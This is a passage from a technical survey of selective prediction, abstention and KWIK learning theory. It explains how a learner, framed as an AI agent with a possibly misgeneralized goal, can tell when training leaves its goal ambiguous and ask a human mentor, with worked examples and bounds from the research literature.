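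Thresholds within r of the true one disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv explain that after m examples, all the consistent hypotheses lie within roughly 1/m of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the class. The learner therefore abstains on at most about θ/m of inputs.

The coefficient can be very large even for simple classes. Suppose each hypothesis labels inputs + inside some interval and − outside it, and the true interval is so narrow that random inputs practically never fall in it. However many negative examples the learner sees, a tiny interval around any new input still fits them all. The disagreement region is then everything except the training inputs, so coverage is zero, even though a classifier that always answered − would almost never be wrong.

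If the true interval covers 5% of the line, then once a training example lands inside it, the learner abstains only near the interval's two ends, on about 4/(n+1) of inputs. With 99 examples, the chance that none lands inside is about 0.6%. The case where none does matters for goals with rare exceptions. An agent that considers "get the coin, except at some narrow range of brightness" a possible goal has to ask at every new brightness level until it finds the exception, if there is one.

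Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define a measure called the *star number*, s, which does not depend on the distribution. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one central hypothesis and, for each input, another hypothesis that differs from the central one on that input and on none of the others. Thresholds have s = 2, because moving a threshold past a distant input also changes the label of every input in between. The star number is infinite for unrestricted intervals and for straight lines in the plane.

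A short symmetry argument links the star number to abstention. Draw n + 1 random inputs and count those that would be in the disagreement region if the learner had labels for only the other n. For each of them, some hypothesis differs from the truth on that input alone, so there can be at most s. Any of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to come last, so after n examples the expected abstention rate is at most

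s / (n + 1)

For thresholds this is 2/(n+1), as before. For intervals at least 0.1 wide, Hanneke and Yang's formula gives a star number of at most 22, so the expected rate after 999 examples is at most 2.2%.

Hanneke and Yang prove that the star number equals the worst-case disagreement coefficient over all distributions. The coefficient therefore predicts abstention for a particular distribution, while the star number bounds it for every distribution. Both rely on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

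A learner can also estimate its abstention rate from its own data. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, use the size of the smallest subset of the training examples that gives the same version space as the full set. For thresholds, that subset is the two examples on either side of the gap between the two classes. If a few examples determine the version space, most new inputs will fall outside the disagreement region.

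For linear classifiers, coverage depends heavily on the input distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener get zero coverage by placing all inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, because the agreement region on each side is a polygon that touches the arc only at its corners, which are training points. When the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, coverage approaches 100% as the number of training examples m grows, and their bound on abstention is proportional to (ln m)^(d²)/m for d features. But with ten features this expression stays above 1 until m reaches about 10^281, so the bound gives no practical guarantee.

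Noise weakens both guarantees. The two-fit test is replaced by one that compares the training error of the best hypothesis overall with that of the best hypothesis giving the opposite label on the new input. The learner abstains if the two errors are close. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under certain conditions on the noise, the rejected region still shrinks at a rate governed by the disagreement coefficient. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv drop those conditions, but their bound on the rejected region includes a multiple of the best hypothesis's error rate. If the best available goal contradicts 5% of the mentor's labels, the bound stays above some multiple of 5% however much data arrives. When the learner does answer, it is only guaranteed to match the best hypothesis in the class, which may be wrong.

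### Linear models

In linear models, the learner can replace the two searches with a simple calculation. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) applied the unanimity rule to semantic parsing, which translates English questions into formal database queries. They represent a question by counts of its words and a query by counts of its symbols. If the rows of a matrix S hold the training questions and the rows of a matrix T hold their queries, a consistent model is a matrix M with SM = T.

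Suppose the training data contain the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Then the learner can work out "area of Ohio" without knowing what any single word means:

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa

More generally, the training data determine the output for an input x exactly when x lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning that x is a sum of multiples of them. If x = αS for some row of coefficients α, then xM = αSM = αT, which is the same for every consistent M. If x lies outside the span, there is a vector v with Sv = 0 but xv ≠ 0. Adding v to a column of M changes the output for x but not the fit to the training data. The flight assistant used similar reasoning when it added two of Alice's constraints and the cost term cancelled.

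The learner can decide when to answer without checking the span. It takes one consistent model, picks a second at random from a small ball of consistent models around the first, and answers only when their outputs are equal. For an input outside the span, the outputs are equal with probability zero, provided the second model varies at random in every direction that the data do not determine. Two runs of ordinary least squares that both return the minimum-norm solution would not work, because they would produce the same matrix and agree on every input.

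Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, which has 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. They used pairs of neighbouring words, because "largest" translates differently in "largest river" and "largest city". Precision, the share of answers that were right, was 100%. Recall, the share of the correct output that the system produced, was 70% for individual symbols and 59% for whole queries. The best parser at the time reached 91.1% on both measures for whole queries, but had no guarantee.

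The researchers point out that the assumptions behind the guarantee were false for this dataset. They had also merged two symbols and dropped the training examples that no linear model could fit. The perfect precision is therefore an empirical result based on about 165 answered questions, and zero errors in 165 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%.

Khani and colleagues used artificial data that did satisfy the assumptions, and chose the training examples to make a least-squares model with a confidence cut-off do as badly as possible. That model made errors at every cut-off, while the unanimity rule made none and lost only recall. They also let the learner request labels only for inputs outside the span of those already labelled, which halved the number of labels needed for the same recall.

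Requiring exact agreement is a problem when the data is noisy. If the learner tolerates any misfit in a model with real-valued entries, slightly altered copies of each consistent matrix also count as consistent, and their outputs differ a little on every input, so the learner abstains on everything. Khani and colleagues avoid this by requiring whole-number entries or by removing suspicious training examples. Reward functions usually take real values, so an agent needs to compare the actions that are best under each one, or allow small differences between their values.

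### Smooth classifiers on fixed features

Modern image classifiers are not linear in their inputs, but we can fix most of the network and reason only about its last part. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, May 2026) takes this approach. A trained network first turns each image into 512 features, and a classification head then gives each class a score. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The method assumes that margins are *Lipschitz*, meaning that between two images whose features are a distance D apart, no margin changes by more than L · D, for a known constant L.

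Suppose the head classifies a labelled cat picture as a cat with margin 2, and L is 4. Then every head that satisfies the constraints has a positive margin for "cat" at any image less than 0.5 away, so they all classify that image as a cat. In general, the heads agree inside a ball around each labelled image, with radius equal to the image's margin divided by L. The learner abstains on images outside all the balls.

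Khosravani tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 26,032 test images of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The method could request labels for only a small share of each set. The table shows the highest coverage it reached with each of three ways of choosing which images to label. Greedy selection picks images whose neighbourhoods cover as much of the set as possible, and farthest-first selection picks the image farthest from those already chosen.

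| Dataset and choice of images | Coverage with 0.5% labelled | Coverage with 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy | 80% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, farthest-first | 14% | 42% |
| SVHN, greedy | 78% | 61% |
| SVHN, random | 68% | 84% |
| SVHN, farthest-first | 34% | 58% |

Fifty well-chosen labels were enough to settle 80% of the CIFAR-10 images. But the features came from a network already trained on the dataset's separate training images, so most of the learning had happened beforehand. At the coverage levels it could reach, the method made about as few errors as confidence thresholds, and often fewer. Khosravani calls it deliberately conservative, because in several settings it could not reach the higher coverage that confidence thresholds allow.

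In another respect the method is not conservative enough for goal ambiguity. It counts a head as consistent only if its margins at the labelled images are at least as large as a lower bound taken from the trained head. A head that classifies all of those images correctly but with smaller margins is excluded, so its disagreement never causes abstention. The margin requirement also explains how coverage on SVHN could fall from 78% to 61% with ten times as many labels. In a fixed hypothesis class, more labels can only shrink the disagreement region, but here each new set of labels produces a new trained head with different margins and a different L.

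Khosravani's guarantee also covers only agreement among the heads, and agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as well-separated classes. All the heads use the trained network's features, so if those features encode the wall next to a coin instead of the coin itself, every head will make the same mistake when the coin moves, and the method may certify their agreement.

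## Counting the questions: KWIK learning

The coverage guarantees for the unanimity rule no longer hold when new inputs don't resemble the training data, as when someone moves the coin in CoinRun. KWIK learning instead limits the total number of questions for every possible sequence of inputs. An agent with such a limit might ask constantly at first in a new environment, but after a known number of answers it would never have to ask again.

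### The protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe learning as a series of rounds between a learner and an environment. Both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a target function h* from H without revealing it, and each round then has four steps:

1. The environment presents an input x, which it may choose to make the task as hard as possible.
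2. The learner outputs a prediction or ⊥.
3. A prediction must be within ε of h*(x). Otherwise the entire run is a failure.
4. If the learner output ⊥, it sees the correct output for x, or a noisy observation of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of ⊥s in a run must stay below a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally, B grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, such as the number of features.

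Two older frameworks share parts of this design. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner gets labels for a random sample and must then predict accurately on further inputs from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary picks the inputs, and the learner must answer every time and sees the right label after each mistake. The total number of mistakes is bounded, but nobody can say when the last one will come. KWIK learning combines the adversarial inputs of mistake-bound learning with the accuracy requirement of PAC learning.

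Most environments aren't adversarial, but an agent's inputs still depend on its own behaviour. In a platform game, each move determines the next screen, so a better player sees different screens from a worse one. Li and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold despite this feedback, and a bound that covers every input sequence provides them.

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have output ⊥. The reverse conversion fails for many classes, so *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes KWIK as a strict restriction of mistake-bound learning. Cortes and colleagues, in *Online Learning with Abstention*, relate KWIK to their own framework, which penalizes abstaining. If the learner saw the label in every round, KWIK would be the case where the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention.

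### A route with unknown costs

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with an agent that has to find the lowest-cost of three routes through a network. Each edge has a vector x of three features, and its cost is the weighted sum w·x. The agent knows the map and all the vectors but not the weights, which are w = [1, 2, 0]. It learns the cost of an edge by crossing it. Like Alice's preferences in the flight example, the weights are an objective that the agent has to infer from data.

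Every route includes four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The routes differ in their other edges:

| Route | Other edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues also give the cost of the bottom route as 15, but their own derivation yields 14.)

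The agent starts with the middle route because it has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression has to pick weights that fit these costs, and [1, 1, 1] is a natural choice. Those weights give the middle route the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again, collects the same data, and never discovers that the top route has a lower cost.

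A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The vector [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so the edge with that vector must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom route must cost 14. This is the span test for linear models. The vector [0, 0, 1] is outside the span, so the cost of the top route is still open. The agent provisionally assumes that the unknown edges are free, so it tries the top route on its second trip and finds that they are. It can now solve for all three weights, and it takes the top route from then on.

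With d features, such an agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times, because on each trip it either takes the best route or observes a cost that the earlier data did not determine.

The regression agent fails in the same way as an agent with a misgeneralized goal. Two sets of weights fit its data, it adopts the wrong one, and its behaviour never produces the evidence that would correct it. The KWIK agent notices the ambiguity but resolves it by trying the uncertain route, which is acceptable only because a bad route in this problem is only slightly worse. An agent with a mentor could ask for the edge's cost before crossing it.

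### Finite classes and exact answers

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues use the enumeration algorithm. It follows the unanimity rule, but after each ⊥ the learner also sees the true label and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. It asks only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so after |H| − 1 questions it is the only one left, and there are no more disagreements to ask about.

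In CoinRun, three rules are consistent with training, so the agent needs to ask at most two questions. If the designers want the coin, one question is enough, because the answer "climb" at the ledge rules out both "go right" and "go to the wall".

The class can be much smaller than the set of inputs. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to stop him. The owner wants to predict fights from the guest list. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible guest lists but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings.

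Some infinite classes need few questions. Suppose the learner must predict the distance from each input point to a hidden point in the plane. The first answer places the hidden point on a circle, and a second answer leaves at most two candidates, where two circles cross. Both candidates are equally far from every point on the line through the first two inputs, so the learner can answer anywhere on that line without knowing which candidate is right. The answer for any input off the line identifies the hidden point, so the bound is three questions.

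Learners for different classes can also be combined. The combined learner asks if any of its parts would ask or if two parts give different answers, and it drops any part that turns out to be wrong. With k parts, it needs at most the sum of their separate bounds plus k − 1. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is either the distance to an unknown point on a line or a linear function. If the learner is told that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, both kinds of function can fit, the first as the distance to 4 and the second as x/3 + 4/3. At input 1 they give 3 and 5/3, so the learner asks, is told 3, and keeps the distance function. An agent could treat two different theories of what its designers want in the same way.

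### Noisy answers

A mentor who sometimes misspeaks makes every question less informative. Li and colleagues start with a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner must estimate to within ε. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of

(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

questions, which is 185 for an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence. If the learner could observe the probability directly, it would need one.

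Choosing between two hypotheses that predict probabilities also takes repeated questions. The learner answers when the two predictions are close enough and asks otherwise. It adds up each hypothesis's squared errors over the questions and eventually drops the one with the larger total. For the same accuracy and confidence, Li and colleagues' formula allows about 3,300 questions. Most of them are needed only if the two predictions are barely different. For predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, about 35 questions would be enough under the same inequality.

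For K hypotheses, the number of questions is at most on the order of (K/ε²) · ln(K/δ). *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) obtains a bound of this form for models that predict the next observation from everything seen so far. Noise therefore multiplies the enumeration algorithm's question count, but the count still grows roughly in proportion to K.

For linear functions of d features, the first KWIK algorithm for noisy data needed up to about d³/ε⁴ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d in the noiseless case. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, reduced this to about d/ε⁴. Their learner keeps the matrix

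Q = (I + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all the inputs it has asked about. For a new input x it computes the length of the vector Qx. A short vector means that earlier answers already pin down the output in this direction, and the learner predicts. If the length is at least some threshold α, it asks.

The proof bounds the number of questions using the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d and always stays positive, and each question lowers it by at least α²/2, so the learner can ask at most 2d/α² questions. With ten features and α = 0.1, that is 2,000. But α has to shrink roughly in proportion to ε², so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by about 16. With ten features and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, d/ε⁴ is 100,000 questions and the older bound, d³/ε⁴, is 10 million, both of which are a lot for a person to answer.

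The tolerance ε solves the problem Khani and colleagues had with exact agreement on noisy data, because a KWIK learner can answer once the remaining differences between models are too small to matter.

### Where the framework came from: exploration

KWIK learning began as a way to analyse reinforcement-learning agents that explore. One such agent, R-max, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It treats a probability as known once it has enough observations, and assumes that anything still unknown leads to the highest possible reward, so it explores unfamiliar states until they become familiar. Li and colleagues identified this distinction between known and unknown as essential. Walsh and colleagues explain that any KWIK learner for the environment's dynamics can be built into such an agent, and that with high probability the agent then takes only a polynomial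 number of suboptimal actions.

Walsh and colleagues also applied the method to unknown rewards. Their simulated stock market had three sectors of two stocks each. An agent received a reward for every rising stock it owned and a penalty for every falling one, but observed only the total. They ran six algorithms 20 times for 250 steps each. The two versions of their KWIK method found good policies fastest. Linear regression without deliberate exploration took longer, and regression with occasional random actions failed to find the correct model.

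The agent in this experiment still receives its reward while it explores. After training, an agent usually receives no reward, which is why CoinRun agents can keep running past the coin without any signal that something is wrong. Such an agent has to ask a mentor about an unknown state, because exploring it gives no reward to learn from.

### Classes that need too many questions

The bound of |H| − 1 is often the best possible. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show this with rules that are each positive on exactly one n-bit string, the same kind of rules as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's worst case. Any new string might be the positive one, so in the worst case the learner gets 2ⁿ − 1 negative answers before it can deduce which string is positive. For 20 bits, this is 1,048,575 questions. A learner that may make one mistake needs no questions,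 because it can predict "negative" every time until its first mistake reveals the positive string.

For example, if a mentor wants the agent to press every button but one, an agent that must never err has to ask about each button, while an agent that may err once asks nothing and presses the forbidden button. Whether avoiding the questions justifies the mistake depends on what the forbidden button does, which the count of mistakes doesn't include.

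Li and colleagues note a similar gap for conjunctions, rules that are true only if every variable on a hidden list is true. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes on n variables, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 variables, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need roughly a million questions.

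Thresholds are also hard because a KWIK learner can't choose its inputs. Given a million possible thresholds, a learner that could choose would find the right one with 20 questions, by halving the range each time. But an adversary can give a KWIK learner inputs that move along the line, so that each answer rules out only one threshold. With a continuum of thresholds, there is no finite bound on the number of questions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns, however, that if the learner chooses the inputs, the human may end up answering weird questions instead of informative ones. The same article considers KWIK learning as another way to predict human answers, and describes a learner that consults 100 experts and asks the human when those with a good record disagree. But it adds that classes more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors are hard to prove KWIK-learnable.

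### Trading mistakes for questions

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many questions a learner needs if it may make up to k mistakes. In their version, the learner sees the true label after every round, including rounds in which it predicts. It counts the surviving hypotheses that predict each label, then gives the majority's answer if the minority is small and asks otherwise.

Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It follows the majority when the minority has fewer than 1,000 members, and asks otherwise. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever side is wrong, so the learner asks at most 1,000 questions before the mistake. If it follows a majority that turns out to be wrong, only the minority of fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survives, and the enumeration algorithm finishes with fewer than 1,000 further questions. The total is below 2,000,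 compared with 999,999 for a learner that may not make a mistake.

With k mistakes, the same reasoning gives a bound of

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

questions. For one mistake, Sayedi and colleagues improve it to √(2|H|), or about 1,400 for a million hypotheses, by lowering the cut-off as hypotheses drop out. They point out that this is a well-known puzzle in disguise. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. The first egg can skip floors, but once it breaks, the second has to go up one floor at a time. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and the last egg to a learner that has none left.

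Li and colleagues had left open whether some "dimension" of a hypothesis class determines how many questions it requires. For yes-or-no labels without noise, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, supply one. They treat learning as a game against an adversary. If the learner guesses on a disputed input, the adversary makes the guess wrong. If the learner outputs ⊥, the adversary picks a label that leaves a hard problem. The dimension E(V, k) is the number of rounds with a mistake or a ⊥ that the adversary can force when the version space is V and the learner has k mistakes left. When none are left,

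E(V, 0) = 1 + max E(V[x, y], 0)

where V[x, y] contains the hypotheses in V that give x the label y, and the maximum is over all disputed inputs and both labels. E is 0 when one hypothesis remains. An optimal learner works out the worst case for each of its three options, "+", "−" and ⊥, and takes the option with the smallest.

For thresholds, Zhang and Chaudhuri find that the dimension is the largest t for which

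1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. No other class of the same finite size is harder. For a million hypotheses this gives the following figures:

| Mistakes the learner may make | Sayedi and colleagues' general bound on questions | Questions plus mistakes, exact worst case for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
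| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 9 | 40 | 20 |

The first mistake saves almost all the questions, and later ones save fewer and fewer. But a mistake helps the learner only if someone tells it about the mistake. Otherwise, it keeps the wrong hypotheses and may repeat the error.

Counting hypotheses is also slow when there are exponentially many, so Sayedi and colleagues looked for faster methods for particular classes. One class consists of rules that label a situation positive if it contains at least one feature from a hidden list. We can read "positive" as "forbidden" and the list as the things a mentor wants left alone. Their learner sorts features into forbidden, harmless and undecided. It answers "forbidden" if a situation contains a forbidden feature, and "allowed" if all the features are harmless. Otherwise, if exactly one feature is undecided, the learner asks, and the answer settles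 that feature. If two or more are undecided, it answers "forbidden" without asking. When that is wrong, all of those features must be harmless, so one mistake settles at least two.

With n features, a learner that makes M mistakes therefore asks at most n − 2M questions. All of its mistakes are false alarms, so it never treats a forbidden situation as allowed. For an agent that can safely do nothing, false alarms are much less serious than the mistake with the button.

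### When no hypothesis is exactly right

All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the target lies in the hypothesis class. Li and colleagues require the bound on questions to hold even if it doesn't, but in that case the predictions need not be accurate. So an agent that has stopped asking may have found the right goal or may have eliminated every goal except a wrong one. The enumeration algorithm detects the problem only if the answers eventually rule out every hypothesis.

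Zhang and Chaudhuri analyse a mild violation, in which the true labels differ from some hypothesis on at most l inputs. They show that even a class with a single hypothesis can then require unlimited questions if the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes. Suppose the mentor's wishes match "get the coin" except in one unforeseen situation. An agent that must never err can't know whether the next new situation is the exception, so it has to keep asking until the exception turns up, which may never happen.

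If the learner may make k mistakes and there are at most l exceptions, with k ≥ l, a finite class again has a finite bound, e(k+1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)), on questions and mistakes together. Each possible exception in effect uses up one of the permitted mistakes. With a million hypotheses, one exception and two permitted mistakes, the bound is about 8,200, compared with 181 without the exception. For some infinite classes, the questions never end unless the learner is allowed more mistakes than there are exceptions.

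Misfit can also be small but present on every input, as when a linear reward function is only approximately right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow for such approximation errors. They prove that an efficient learner that tolerates these errors still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but find that learning can be substantially slower even in simple problems.

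A construction with linear functions shows how much slower learning can be. A space of 2,000 dimensions contains a set of more than 480 million vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with every pair's inner product between −0.2 and 0.2. Let the true function be 1 on one of these vectors and 0 on the others. The linear function whose weights equal that special vector is 1 on it and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the others, so its error is never more than 0.2. Suppose the learner's answers must be within 0.4 of the truth, which is twice that error. No single number is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1, so the learner has to ask about each new vector until it finds the special one. If the true function were exactly linear, 2,000 questions would be enough. Here the learner can need more than 480 million, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension.

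## Abstaining when some inputs are hostile

KWIK bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, while the coverage bounds for the unanimity rule assume that deployment resembles training. Real deployments usually fall between the two, with mostly ordinary inputs and a few that are strange or chosen to mislead the system. In this setting, it is reasonable to require that the system make few mistakes whatever the inputs and rarely abstain on ordinary ones, with no limit on how often it abstains on the rest.

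The results depend on the *VC dimension* d of the hypothesis class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for half-planes, which split the plane along a straight line.

### A batch of unlabelled test inputs

A system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 may miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this example to motivate *PQ learning*. The learner gets n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result must satisfy

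(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε

The first term refers to P because nobody can guarantee few rejections on Q. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, the learner may have to reject them all.

Suppose the hypotheses are intervals and all 1,000 training examples are negative, so the unanimity rule rejects every new input. Always answering "negative" works on ordinary inputs, but anyone who finds one input inside the true interval can submit it repeatedly. The learner can limit the damage by using the unlabelled test inputs. The true interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, so the learner can count the test inputs in each gap, reject those in any gap with more than ten, and answer "negative" on the rest. It then makes at most ten errors. If the 1,000 test inputs are ordinary, each gap holds about one of them on average, and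 the learner rejects only about 0.6% of them.

For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Pick a hypothesis h that fits the training data.
2. Search for another hypothesis that also fits the training data but differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, reject all inputs on which the two differ, and repeat step 2 with the remaining test inputs. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything not rejected.

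Each repetition rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. The true function is one of the candidates in step 2, so when the search fails, at most a fraction ε of the test inputs can be both accepted and mislabeled by h. Rejectron rarely rejects new inputs from P because it never rejects a training input.

In CoinRun, Rejectron could compare "go right" with "get the coin" on 10,000 unlabelled screens from levels with a moved coin, and reject the screens where they differ. But if only 20 of those screens show a coin on a ledge and ε is 1%, Rejectron lets the agent act on all 20, whereas under the unanimity rule the agent would ask. This tolerance keeps Rejectron from rejecting everything, but it leaves the agent unprotected against rare ambiguities, however bad their consequences.

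The guarantee holds even if an adversary knows h and picks the test inputs to defeat it. The error and rejection rates are both about √(d/n), compared with d/n when P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. For d = 10, their bound reaches 1% with about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. If the best hypothesis errs on a share η of inputs, the guaranteed rates can't fall below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where training data under-represent some people, because the rejections would be spread unevenly across people.

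The search in step 2 can also be computationally intractable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a seemingly easier task, in which the learner only accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. But *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to convert any efficient learner for this task into an efficient PQ learner, which decides input by input. PQ learning is intractable even for half-spaces, which generalize half-planes to any number of dimensions, so the seemingly easier task is intractable too unless one makes assumptions about the training distribution.

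### One input at a time

An agent usually has to respond before it has seen the rest of the batch. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed an online version, the *adversarial injection model*. Each round has three steps:

1. An adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets nature draw one from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner answers or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was injected.

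Every mistake counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

The unanimity rule makes no mistakes here, so it can only err by abstaining. The adversary can't enlarge the disagreement region, because injected inputs come with correct labels and can only remove hypotheses. For thresholds, the rule abstains on at most about 2 ln T ordinary inputs in T rounds, much as in selective sampling. But if the hypotheses are intervals and the true one is very narrow, the rule abstains on nearly every input, even without an adversary.

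Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a few mistakes. For a single interval, their learner answers "negative" if the nearest examples on both sides are negative, "positive" if both are positive, and abstains otherwise. Its first mistake reveals a point inside the interval. After that, only the locations of the interval's two ends are uncertain, so the learner never makes a second mistake, and its abstentions on ordinary inputs grow only with the logarithm of T. An agent that used this rule for "get the coin, except in some narrow range of brightness" would assume the exception didn't exist until it had violated it once.

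### Learners that know the ordinary distribution

A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do something similar for any class of finite VC dimension. Let ρ_k be the probability that the consistent hypotheses can label k new ordinary inputs in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability of the disagreement region. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine these probabilities into one measure of the remaining ambiguity:

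Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

For each input, the learner works out what Θ would become under either label. It abstains if both values are above three quarters of the current one. Otherwise it answers with the label that has the larger value. If the answer is wrong, Θ drops to the smaller value, so each mistake removes at least a quarter of the ambiguity. Since Θ starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most

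d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes. An ordinary input rarely keeps Θ high under both labels, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T gives at most two such abstentions and on the order of d log T mistakes. For d = 1 and a million rounds, that is 48 mistakes. The original algorithm by Goel and colleagues had a bound of about d² log T.

With thresholds, this learner keeps guessing as long as the gap between the two labels contains more than a fraction 1/T of ordinary inputs. It abstains only when the gap is so narrow that an input inside it was probably injected. For this class, the unanimity rule is better because it makes no mistakes.

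### Learners that do not

A learner can use its past inputs as a substitute for the true distribution, but an adversary can distort that history. Suppose a threshold learner has seen 20 ordinary inputs. It removes each in turn and checks whether the others still determine its label. Only the two inputs on either side of the gap between the labels fail this check, so the learner estimates that 10% of ordinary inputs are ambiguous. If an adversary injects 980 copies of an input far from the gap, the estimate falls to 0.2%, although the gap hasn't changed.

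Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that no method can avoid this problem entirely. In their construction, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis labels the nodes on one root-to-leaf path positive and all other nodes negative. This class of hypotheses has a VC dimension of only 1.

In one example, the learner faces a million rounds, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and each node has 1,000 children. The inputs in each block are random children of the node that the true path has reached, and exactly one of those children is positive. One secretly chosen block contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary injected the inputs in all the other blocks. Since the blocks look alike, each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. An answer is at least as likely to be an error when a child appears for the first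 time and the positive one has not yet appeared. About 430 such rounds occur per block, so the learner must expect at least 430 errors over all the blocks. If it knew the ordinary distribution, it could limit itself to 48 mistakes and two abstentions.

In general, the unavoidable error grows as √T. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension d without knowing the distribution. For any chosen α between 0 and 1/3, it makes about T^(3α) mistakes and abstains on about d² · T^(1−α) ordinary inputs. Later in 2026, Blanchard and colleagues improved these bounds to T^α and d · T^(1−α), and showed that no learner does better for some classes. Their method counts the ambiguous inputs in the history rather than measuring their share, so an adversary can't dilute the measure by adding copies.

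For half-planes over a million rounds, ignoring constants, α = 1/2 gives 1,000 mistakes and 3,000 abstentions, while α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 95,000 abstentions. For general classes, both methods assume that the adversary fixes its injections in advance. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adversary that reacts to the learner.

### Brackets

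All of these methods assume realizability. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the adversary choose the labels as well. It then compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis in the class.

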